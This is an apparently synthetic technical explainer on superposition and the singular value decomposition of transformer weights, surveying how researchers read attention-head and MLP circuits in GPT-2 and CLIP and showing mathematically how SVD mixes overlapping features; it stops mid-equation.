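# Superposition, non-orthogonal features and the singular value decomposition of transformer circuits

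## Features, superposition and the singular value decomposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by studying its weights and internal activity. One of its tools is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simple, mutually perpendicular parts. For a weight matrix inside a transformer, the SVD gives a ranked list of directions, and researchers often interpret each direction as one function. Whether this is justified depends on how the network stores information. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, and that many features cannot all be perpendicular.

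### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the rest of the computation in terms that most later work has adopted. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back through another linear map. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

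Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) that always act in pairs. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, takes the stream vectors at two positions and returns a score for how much one token attends to the other. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from an attended token and which directions of the stream it writes the copy to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the stream has 768 dimensions but each head works through only 64, so a head's QK and OV matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank 64 at most.

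The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to write back to the stream. The entries between the two matrices are its neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Analysts usually fold the bias terms and most of the normalisation before each layer into the neighbouring matrices, and the formulas below leave them out.

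A circuit is the part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define it as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Their example, indirect object identification (IOI), has become a standard test bed. The model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to reduce how much a later group, the name mover heads, attends to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

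The nodes of this circuit are whole heads. Heads are a convenient unit, but the architecture allows a head to do several jobs. If one does, a diagram of heads is too coarse, and a finer account needs a smaller unit.

### Features as directions

The term "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that people find intelligible, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They preferred the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. They also noted that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" do not, which matters for any method that may output sums and differences. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) add that a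 feature must have some functional role in the model. Taken together, these accounts describe a feature as a property of the input that the model represents and uses. The working assumption is that the model represents a feature as a direction, or a small subspace, in activation space.

Suppose there are n features and the activation vector h has d dimensions. Feature i has a value fᵢ, zero when the property is absent, and a direction wᵢ of length one. The activation is then the sum

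h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

where the columns of W are the feature directions. The simplest way to read feature i back out is to project h onto its direction:

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, with j running over all the other features.

The sum on the right is interference. It is zero for every input only if wᵢ is perpendicular to all the other directions. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must interfere when n exceeds d. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions.

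The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in the space grows exponentially with d if every pair may overlap by up to some small ε, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of n(n − d)/d on the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs. Directions reach that bound exactly when they are isotropic, meaning spread evenly enough over the space that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

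A small example is five features arranged in a plane as a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the projection onto w₁ is 1.31 instead of 1. Levine uses this number to illustrate interference. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, the angle between them is 144° and the projection is only 0.19. The pentagon is isotropic, so no other arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane has less total overlap.

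### Why sparse features make superposition affordable

With errors of that size one might wonder why a network would ever end up with such a code. Elhage and colleagues answered with a model small enough to inspect completely. It receives n feature values, each zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. It compresses them to h = Wf in fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild them as

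f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b),

where b is a bias vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The training loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by a chosen importance.

"Toy Models of Superposition" trained a small ReLU model to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the model represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stored only the two most important features at every sparsity.

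The difference lies in what interference costs. In the linear version each overlap between two stored features adds its square to the loss, and that price always exceeds the benefit of an extra feature. The ReLU changes the price. If only one feature is active, a negative overlap pushes the other readouts below zero, where the ReLU deletes the error, and a slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. What remains is the damage when several features are active together, and with sparse features that seldom happens. (Features that tend to occur together produce other arrangements.)

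Shi and colleagues work through a simple case in which two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, share a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads f₁ from the positive part of h and f₂ from the negative part errs only when both features are active, which has probability p². With p = 0.05, it explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains 50% whatever the value of p. Using the whole dimension for f₁ and always decoding f₂ as zero would give a total error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared code, which is ten times as much when p = 0.05.

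This dependence on the decoder matters for attention heads because their QK and OV matrices only project and multiply, so they don't filter out interference. Interference in the stream passes into the attention scores and the copied vectors, and only the softmax or a later MLP layer could remove it. Linear decoding is also weaker in the general theory. Sparse optimisation can recover k active features from a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, according to Shi and colleagues, but a single linear map that must work for every combination of k active features needs a number that grows nearly as fast as k².

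Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real language models. A plausible argument that superposition is likely there too is that the residual stream is crowded. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* counts about 100 neurons in the layers below for every dimension of the stream halfway up a 50-layer transformer. The layers above have as many neurons, which can read only from that same stream. This argument does not measure superposition, because nobody has a list of a real model's features to check against.

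Some features share a subspace because they are related in the data. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this structural interference and distinguishes it from incidental interference, which is a side effect of crowding. In its example, the features of a hand game share one subspace and the features of a coin share another, perpendicular to the first. A method that separated the hand-game features into independent directions would discard a relation that the model had learned.

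### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition entered the literature as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, and people still conflate the two. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose one feature is "the text is French", another is "the text mentions a dog", and each lies along its own neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45°, an example Shi and colleagues use, one neuron carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the other carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both respond to French and to dogs. There is still no superposition, because the two features lie in perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space and each can be read out exactly. Rotating back gives each feature its own neuron again.

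A rotation cannot remove superposition, because it leaves the angles between feature directions unchanged. A more general change of basis can also stretch the space, which changes how much the features overlap. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) explains at length that the size of these overlaps depends on the inner product used. Stretching can make feature directions perpendicular only if they are linearly independent. When the number of features n is larger than the number of dimensions d, they cannot be linearly independent, so no change of basis makes them all perpendicular.

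An analyst therefore faces two problems, and only one of them is finding the right axes. The residual stream certainly poses that problem, because its coordinate axes have no special meaning. One could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which singles out their axes. For the stream, an analyst has to get directions from somewhere else, and the weight matrices are an obvious place to look.

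### The singular value decomposition

Every real matrix M of rank r can be written as

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each term is a matrix of rank one. Multiplying a vector x by σₖuₖvₖᵀ measures how much of x lies along vₖ, scales that number by σₖ, and outputs the result along uₖ. The numbers σₖ are the singular values, which are positive and in decreasing order. The vectors vₖ are the right singular vectors, and the vectors uₖ are the left singular vectors. Within each set, the vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. A singular direction is one such term, with its input direction vₖ, output direction uₖ and singular value σₖ.

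A greedy procedure can construct the decomposition, and the explainer *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* uses it to prove that the decomposition exists. The first vector, v₁, is the unit vector that M stretches most, σ₁ is the length of Mv₁, and u₁ is its direction. Each later vₖ is the unit vector that M stretches most among those perpendicular to all the earlier v's, with σₖ and uₖ defined in the same way, and the procedure stops when M sends every remaining vector to zero. The procedure requires only the v's to be perpendicular, but the u's turn out to be perpendicular too. If the singular values are all different, the result is unique up to a simultaneous change of sign in uₖ and vₖ.

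By the Eckart–Young theorem, cutting the sum off after k terms gives the best approximation to M by any matrix of rank k. "Best" means that the error matrix is as small as possible, measured either by the sum of its squared entries or by the most it can stretch a unit vector. This is a good reason to look at the top singular directions first, although the criterion does not account for which inputs the model receives.

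Sources differ on which side of M the input stands. Under the convention adopted here M acts on column vectors, as in Mx, so right singular vectors read from the stream and left singular vectors write to it. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use row vectors and compute xM, which makes the left vectors read and the right ones write. A QK matrix writes nothing to the stream. For a query token x and a key token y its score is

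xᵀMy = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ·x)(vₖ·y),

so both sides read, the left singular vectors from the attending token and the right ones from the token under consideration. Franco and colleagues use this same form.

Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the SVD to a matrix whose rows are activation vectors from many inputs, with their mean subtracted. The right singular vectors of that matrix are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and the squared singular values are proportional to the variances along them. PCA describes the data as the network encodes it, whereas the SVD of a weight matrix describes what one component could do to any vector it received. Their leading directions can be completely different, since a head may strongly amplify a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

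An MLP layer also pairs input directions with output directions, one pair per neuron. But it has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the directions on each side cannot all be perpendicular. The SVD cannot return such a set, because its directions are always perpendicular on each side. For a head of GPT-2 small, it gives at most 64 pairs, regardless of how many features the head responds to or the angles between them. Ahmad and colleagues treat these pairs as the head's separate subfunctions. But a model in superposition has more features than this, and they are not perpendicular. If a head reads two features whose directions overlap, at most one of them can coincide with an input singular vector. Franco and colleagues accept that several features can line up with a head's singular vectors only if those features are themselves nearly perpendicular.

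## How circuits are read from singular vectors

The SVD of a weight matrix gives directions and singular values. To work out what a direction does, the analyst has to connect it to something already understood, most easily the model's vocabulary.

### Reading directions through the vocabulary

In 2022 two researchers at the AI company Conjecture tried to interpret the singular vectors of weight matrices in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. A singular vector that reads from or writes to the residual stream has one entry per stream dimension, so it can be multiplied by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream vector into logits. This gives a score to each of about 50,000 tokens. The analyst then looks for a common theme among the highest-scoring tokens.

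For one head in block 22, different singular vectors of the OV matrix gave lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in the same block had a less unified subject, with lists covering frost, rain, killing and dogs. The top singular vector often listed only very common words. The researchers estimated that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks were highly interpretable.

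They also labelled 960 directions by hand, the first 40 from the input matrix of each MLP layer, in about six hours. A direction passed if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. The share that passed rose with depth, and most directions in the earliest blocks failed. Within a layer, the first direction usually failed, the middle ones were the easiest to interpret, and the later ones became harder. They then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and a second prompt to check each label. GPT-3 also accepted about 70–80% overall, but its acceptance rate did not fall over those 30 directions. The researchers called this a major inconsistency with their own labels and warned that GPT-3 tended to assign meanings to token lists that had none.

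A control that applied the same procedure to random Gaussian matrices yielded no themes, so the unembedding does not turn just any direction into a coherent list. The control is weaker evidence for the singular vectors themselves, because it does not compare them with other directions in the same trained matrix. A head that mostly handles words about writing might give lists about writing along many directions.

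Some directions clearly mixed several themes. The researchers rejected these when labelling, and concluded from them that "pure directions at least cannot be correct as a hypothesis". A direction can also carry two themes without looking mixed, as with one singular vector that had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. This resembles the code h = f₁ − f₂ from the toy models, in which two features that seldom occur together share a dimension, so a singular vector can lie along the right line and still represent two features.

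Reading a direction this way assumes that it means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end, because the model applies its unembedding only to the final stream vector. The poor results in early blocks may therefore be due to the method as much as to the network. The method also works only for features that a list of words can express. QK matrices gave much poorer lists than OV matrices, and the researchers suspected this was because QK matrices play a more syntactic role. A head that attends to repeated or neighbouring tokens, for example, isn't tied to particular words.

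Token lists show what a direction resembles, and to find out whether the model uses it the researchers deleted single terms, replacing M by M − σₖuₖvₖᵀ. Deleting the "fire" term of one head lowered the log-probability of "fire", on a prompt that called for the word, by much more than deleting other terms did. Deleting an "ice" term raised it. But a deletion in one head or one MLP layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which they put down to processing that is highly distributed through the network. (Commenters on their post also objected to the SVD itself, partly because of its limit on the number of directions.)

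### Finding channels between heads

A circuit needs a component that writes a direction and a later one that reads it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such pairs in GPT-2 small, where the IOI circuit already told them which heads ought to be connected. They began with the composition score from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If A is the OV matrix of an earlier head and B is a matrix through which a later head reads, the score is

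‖BA‖ / (‖B‖ ‖A‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. (If the signal enters through the later head's query, B is the transpose of its QK matrix.) A high score means that the earlier head writes largely where the later one reads.

The score was mostly noise when computed on whole heads, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score above random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then replaced A with a single singular term σuvᵀ. The singular value cancels and, because u and v have length one, the score becomes ‖Bu‖/‖B‖, which measures how strongly the later head reads the direction that this term writes. If only one of a head's 64 terms leads to a particular reader, that connection is hard to detect in the score for the whole matrix, which combines all 64.

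In the IOI circuit, inhibition heads reduce a name mover's attention to the repeated name. Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) is an inhibition head, and 9.9 is a name mover. For the connection between them, one term of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average. The other three inhibition heads also had a single dominant term each. Head 3.0, which detects duplicate tokens, connected to the inhibition heads through two terms. These connections run through the later head's query and value. For connections through the key, Merullo and colleagues tested a head that attends to the previous token and an induction head, which continues repeated sequences, but no term stood out. They also found a single-term channel from an inhibition head to a name mover in Pythia-160m, a model of similar size.

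To test whether the model uses these channels, they measured how much more the name mover attends to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Deleting the dominant term from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the dominant term in each inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the term with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The size of the singular values was therefore a poor guide to what the heads contribute to the task.

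Because a single term writes along a single line, the experimenters could also replace a head's whole output with a chosen point on that line. Moving the point one way turned the name mover's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way turned attention away from the second, regardless of which names they were. The channel therefore carries something like the position of the name to avoid, rather than its identity.

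Interventions on a subspace can mislead, since an artificial vector may change the output in a way that has little to do with the model's normal mechanism. Merullo and colleagues addressed this by copying the values along the inhibition directions from one prompt to a minimally different one. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the two names and switched the model's answer in 35% of cases. Makelov and colleagues, who had raised the problem, had used gradient descent to fit a single direction to this task, with results of 111.5% and 45.1% on the same two measures. Their baseline results were −8% and 0%. Directions taken from the weights therefore came fairly close to one fitted directly to the behaviour, though Merullo and colleagues needed the known circuit to choose which heads to examine.

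A harder task gives the most informative result for superposition. The prompt lists several objects and repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. With more than two objects, moving along one inhibition direction could send the name mover's attention only to the first or the last. Merullo and colleagues varied three inhibition terms together and recorded which object received the most attention at each point in the resulting three-dimensional space. Each list position had its own wedge of the space. The wedges narrowed as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

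Placing the activations in the wedge for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The experimenters had to know the correct position to choose the wedge, so the gain measures control over the model, not the model's own ability. The SVD found the space in which the positions lie, but three dimensions have only three perpendicular axes, so most of the eight positions do not have a singular vector of their own.

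Many models use rotary position embeddings, which transform the queries and keys according to their positions before the model compares them. The query and key weights then no longer combine into one fixed QK matrix, so Merullo and colleagues could not compute query or key composition scores for these models.

### Tracing an attention score to its sources

Comparing weights shows which channels exist, but a head may use different channels on different inputs. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, therefore start from a specific prompt and pair of tokens. They append a constant 1 to each stream vector so that the QK matrix can include the bias terms. The score for attending token x and attended token y is then exactly the sum of the head's 64 singular terms, σₖ(uₖ·x)(vₖ·y).

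In most cases a few terms are large and positive, and the rest are small or cancel out. To separate them, Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Suppose the terms are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The last four add up to −1, and adding the 5 would bring the sum above zero, so the rule discards those four and keeps 9 and 5. This method requires no training, whereas Ahmad and colleagues learn a mask that selects singular directions.

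On 256 IOI prompts, the rule typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The choice of terms was fairly consistent and matched each head's known function. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one term. Inhibition head 8.6 used about six. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, as expected of a head that compares whole token identities. The counts were also small on 256 unrelated text fragments from the Pile, a large collection of documents, so the sparsity is not specific to IOI. Franco and colleagues later worked out when such sparsity should appear and tested this prediction in a toy model.

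The next step is to find which earlier heads produced the signal. The kept vectors uₖ span a small subspace for the attending token, and the kept vₖ span another for the attended token. Every earlier head has added some output to one or both tokens. Franco and Crovella project those outputs onto the kept directions and weight each projection by the square root of its singular value, which divides the singular value equally between the two tokens. They keep the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution. If one of those heads puts more than half of its attention on a single token, they repeat the procedure from that head. A trace needs only one run of the model per prompt and no altered prompts for comparison.

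When contributions to a name mover were measured using all 64 directions, many earlier heads scored highly and the known connections did not stand out. With only the kept directions, head 8.6 stood out clearly. The full trace, started from three name movers, led back to the first layers and revealed some very active heads that Wang and colleagues had not discussed. Restricted to its most frequent edges, the trace contained 69% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to that circuit. The comparison doesn't show whether the other 48% are false positives or heads that the earlier study missed.

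Causal tests helped settle this for individual edges. For an edge between two heads, the experimenters subtracted the earlier head's signal from the residual stream or added it a second time. Almost every subtraction they tested made the model worse at IOI, and adding the signal generally made it better. These local interventions changed the stream very little, and the vectors before and after usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

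Each change took two forms. A local change altered only the input of the later head, while a global change altered the earlier head's output, so that every later component could respond to it. The global change had the larger effect for some edges, presumably because several paths share the signal. For other edges the local change had the larger effect, perhaps because later components compensated for the global one. Sharing a signal across paths matters for the claim that a function is modular, because a signal can occupy a few directions and still be impossible to edit without affecting several heads.

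Franco and Crovella state that their reading relies on a "local non-superposition assumption". The model as a whole may store far more features than it has dimensions, but the features that a head needs for a given task should be nearly perpendicular to each other. Even then, they expect each feature to be encoded by a few singular vectors together rather than by one. They argue that such a code would let a head respond to more subspaces than its 64 dimensions would otherwise allow. Their basic unit, the signal, is therefore the whole subspace that the kept vectors span. This is a weaker claim than one function per singular direction, and a safer one if features overlap.

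The 2024 method explains a raw score, but a head's behaviour depends on the softmax, which compares that score with the scores of all the other tokens. A high score has little effect if every token has one. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replaced the raw score with relative attention, the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others. If ȳ is the average of the other tokens' stream vectors, relative attention equals

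Σₖ σₖ (uₖ·x)(vₖ·(y − ȳ)),

so the same decomposition applies. It also has a useful link to the softmax. Among m tokens, an attention weight above 1/m means that the exponential of the token's score exceeds the average of all the exponentials. That average is never less than the exponential of the average score. The token's score must therefore be above average, and its relative attention is positive.

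Franco and Crovella use relative attention to state the problem more precisely. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended as it did. There are infinitely many possible subspaces, so they consider only those spanned by singular vectors. They choose the smallest set of singular vectors whose terms add up to the relative attention, and then the smallest set of earlier contributions that does the same. The resulting circuits, one for each prompt, performed comparably to the first published circuit for each task.

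The method also found what Franco and Crovella call control signals. When a head has nothing useful to do, it often places most of its attention on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The 2024 traces left these cases out, but the new ones linked them to low-dimensional signals, which were on the attended token in GPT-2 and on the attending token in Gemma-2 2B, a more recent Google model. Franco and Crovella report "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads". Each SVD describes one head's weights, so an analyst can find such coordination only by comparing the signals of different heads.

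These traces probably contained some noise. Franco and Crovella had already said that their first selection rule might be too permissive. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the 2025 method, producing circuits that are "much less noisy" and signals that can often be described briefly in ordinary language. The refined method includes token embeddings and MLP layers among the possible sources of a signal, whereas the 2024 study traced only attention heads.

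### Vision models and CLIP

*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Xu Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same decomposition to study local and global attention in image models, and *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the OV matrices of CLIP. CLIP is a model trained to place images near their captions in a shared space. Its image encoder is a transformer that processes image patches instead of words. An analyst can project a singular vector from that encoder into the shared space and compare it with the embeddings of written concepts, much as the Conjecture researchers compared directions with tokens.

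Gentile and colleagues use an algorithm that describes each vector as a sum of several concepts with positive weights, usually five concepts from a list of more than 1.3 million. They argue that using only the closest concept might reduce a vector for "a red apple" to "red" or "apple" if the list contained only those two. The algorithm starts with the closest concept, subtracts its contribution, and looks for another that fits the remainder. It also scores candidates higher if they resemble the concepts already chosen.

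For one output vector in the last layer, the algorithm chose "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". These all name one colour, so a sum of several concepts need not mean that the vector carries several features. A concept list this long will inevitably split a single feature into near-synonyms. But the algorithm also rewards choosing concepts that agree in this way. Without the reward, it reconstructed the vectors more accurately but chose less coherent concepts. Even with the reward, it decomposed a vector from a head that otherwise handled materials into "comforting drink", "paramount titles", "steel wines" and "stainless iron". The paper's label for this vector was "steel + drink".

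These descriptions are therefore coherent partly because of the method, so high coherence ratings from a language model do not prove that each singular vector is one feature. Even descriptions with 50 concepts did not reproduce every vector perfectly. Gentile and colleagues attribute the remainder to noise or to information that words cannot express. A vector that mixes overlapping features would leave a similar remainder, and the reconstruction scores alone do not distinguish these explanations. The remainder seems to matter little for ordinary classification, since replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions barely changed CLIP's accuracy on several benchmarks.

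Because the weights are positive, each description also covers only one direction along a singular vector, and the opposite direction may mean something else, as with fire and ice in GPT-2. The descriptions were also less accurate in earlier layers. Gentile and colleagues suggest that this is partly because CLIP's final projection fits those layers less well. Reading vectors through the vocabulary has the same problem in language models.

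A mixed direction can still be useful for editing. Gentile and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds against backgrounds from the wrong habitat. A language model rated how strongly the description of each of the 4,096 singular vectors from the last four layers related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers then set the singular values of the related vectors to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the hardest group of pictures. Removing the same number of vectors at random lowered both figures slightly. An older method that removes whole heads reached 81.8% and 68.0%, so most of the improvement did not require splitting the heads into singular directions.

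## What the decomposition does to overlapping features

Some singular directions mix unrelated themes, like the one in CLIP that combined steel and drink. Overlap between features is enough to produce such mixtures. The easiest way to see this is to build a matrix from features chosen in advance and compare its singular vectors with those features.

### Two overlapping features

Let M be a sum of n feature terms,

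M = s₁y₁x₁ᵀ + s₂y₂x₂ᵀ + … + sₙyₙxₙᵀ.

Term i reads the input along the unit vector xᵢ and writes along the unit vector yᵢ with strength sᵢ. Assume that the outputs are all perpendicular to each other, while the inputs may overlap. (The input matrix of an MLP layer always has this form, with one term per neuron, though its neurons need not be features.)

The right singular vectors of M are the eigenvectors of MᵀM, meaning the vectors that MᵀM only rescales. The scaling factors, or eigenvalues, are the squared singular values. Because the outputs are perpendicular, the products of different terms vanish and

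MᵀM = s₁²x₁x₁ᵀ + s₂²x₂x₂ᵀ + … + sₙ²xₙxₙᵀ.

If the inputs are perpendicular too, this matrix sends each xᵢ to sᵢ²xᵢ, so each feature is an eigenvector. The SVD then returns exactly the features, as long as their strengths differ. But if two inputs overlap, the matrix sends x₁ to s₁²x₁ + s₂²(x₁·x₂)x₂, which is not a multiple of x₁.

If two inputs are 60° apart and both have strength 1, the eigenvectors are their sum, with eigenvalue 1 + cos 60° = 1.5, and their difference, with eigenvalue 1 − cos 60° = 0.5. The singular values are therefore 1.22 and 0.71. The first singular vector lies halfway between the features, 30° from each, and the second is 60° from the line of either one, so neither is a feature. The left singular vectors, (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and (y₁ − y₂)/√2, also mix the two outputs, even though the true outputs are perpendicular.

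Projecting the difference vector onto the vocabulary would put the words for one feature at one end and the words for the other at the opposite end, even though the two features point in fairly similar directions. So the vector in GPT-2 medium with fire at one end and ice at the other has two possible explanations. The model may store fire and ice as opposites on one line, or it may store them as overlapping features and the SVD returns their difference. In the second case, we would expect another singular vector of the same head to have both sets of words at the same end.

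The entries of M do not determine which description is right, because the same matrix equals both y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ and σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ. Both are sums of two rank-one terms with perpendicular outputs. The SVD gives the second because its inputs are perpendicular too. Any other method would also need a criterion from outside the matrix, such as which terms are needed on which inputs (the approach of parameter decomposition). In an MLP, the neuron axes provide such a criterion, but the output of an OV matrix has no comparable axes.

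When the strengths are unequal, the decomposition recovers the stronger feature more accurately. With the same two inputs and strengths of 3 and 1, the first singular vector is within 3° of the strong feature, x₁. The second must be perpendicular to the first, which puts it about 33° from the weak feature, x₂. Making the strong feature even stronger hardly improves this, since a vector perpendicular to x₁ is always at least 30° from x₂. The second vector is about 1.15x₂ − 0.63x₁, so its token list would again show an apparent contrast between the two features.

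For any pair less than 90° apart, with x₁ at least as strong as x₂, the angle θ between x₁ and the first singular vector satisfies

tan 2θ = s₂² sin 2φ / (s₁² + s₂² cos 2φ),

where φ is the angle between the features. When the features are nearly perpendicular, the right-hand side is approximately 2(x₁·x₂)s₂²/(s₁² − s₂²). The mixing therefore depends on the overlap relative to the difference in squared strength, and a small overlap does not guarantee a small error. Suppose the cosine between the inputs is only 0.05, which makes them 87° apart, and the squared strengths are 1.1 and 1. The first singular vector is then about 22° from the stronger feature, and the second about 25° from the weaker one. With exactly equal strengths, any overlap at all, however small, gives the full sum and difference.

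The analysis so far assumes perpendicular outputs. If the outputs overlap, MᵀM gains cross terms, and the singular vectors can mix features even when their inputs are perpendicular. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small writes to only 64 dimensions, so its outputs must overlap if it carries more than 64 features.

### More features than dimensions

If three inputs of equal strength lie in a plane, 120° apart, their outer products add up to 1.5 times the identity matrix. Both singular values are therefore 1.22, so any pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the plane is a valid pair of singular vectors. The SVD can return at most one of the three features, and only by chance. The other singular vector then points along the difference between the remaining two.

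A network could still use these three features. All their overlaps are negative, so when only one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly, as Shi and colleagues show. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the network cannot distinguish them from an input with no active features. With sparse features the code would work on most inputs, but its singular vectors identify only the plane containing the features.

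A matrix of rank r has only r singular directions with nonzero singular values, so the third feature could not have had its own direction anyway. The pentagon from the toy models has the same limit, but its features overlap on the output side. Its weight matrix W maps each feature from a separate input axis to one of five directions in a plane. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which uses this type of model as a test, takes the true mechanisms to be rank-one matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. The pentagon therefore has five mechanisms, but the SVD of W has only two terms, and because both have singular value 1.58, their axes in the plane are arbitrary.

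*Spectral Superposition* studies such models using Elhage and colleagues' measure of the share of a dimension that each feature receives: 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and 2/3 for each feature in a triangle. These shares can never total more than the number of dimensions. The paper proves that if they reach this limit, every feature is an eigenvector of WWᵀ, which at first looks favourable to the SVD. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features each, the totals came very close to the limit, though a few features departed from the pattern when features were very sparse.

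In these models, nearly every feature is a valid singular vector, but it shares its eigenvalue with other directions that are just as valid. In the paper's example of a hand game and a coin, the plane containing rock, paper and scissors has eigenvalue 3/2, and the axis containing heads and tails has eigenvalue 2. The SVD separates the coin from the hand game, but within the hand game it returns two arbitrary perpendicular axes, at most one of which lies along a feature. If the model stored a second hand game of the same shape in another plane, that plane would also have eigenvalue 3/2, and the SVD could not separate the two games.

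### Close singular values

Exactly equal singular values are unlikely in a trained network, but nearly equal ones cause almost the same trouble, because a tiny change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle. If one of the three features in the plane becomes 0.1% stronger than the others, the first singular vector lies exactly along that feature. Giving the extra 0.1% to a different feature moves the vector to that feature's line, 60° away.

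According to *Further Details*, part of Netlib's guide to the linear algebra library LAPACK, the bound on the numerical error in a singular vector grows as the gap between its singular value and the nearest other one shrinks. If a group of singular values are close together but far from all the others, the space spanned by their singular vectors can still be well determined, even if the individual vectors are unreliable. Regardless of these gaps, a change of size ε in the matrix moves each singular value by at most ε, according to Netlib's *Conditioning*.

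The same rule covers any small change to the weights, including training noise. An analyst can check stability by looking at the gaps between singular values, or by adding a little noise to the matrix and repeating the decomposition. A singular vector can pass this check without being a feature. The pair of equally strong features 60° apart has widely separated singular values, so its singular vectors are stable, but they are sums and differences of the features. Failing the check is more informative, because it suggests treating the directions as one subspace, as Franco and Crovella do with the vectors that carry a signal.

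### Opposite features on one axis

The SVD does not fix the sign of a singular direction, because replacing u and v by −u and −v leaves σuvᵀ unchanged. This ambiguity matters when two features share a line by pointing in opposite directions, as in the code h = f₁ − f₂.

If x₂ = −x₁, the two feature terms combine into

M = (s₁y₁ − s₂y₂)x₁ᵀ,

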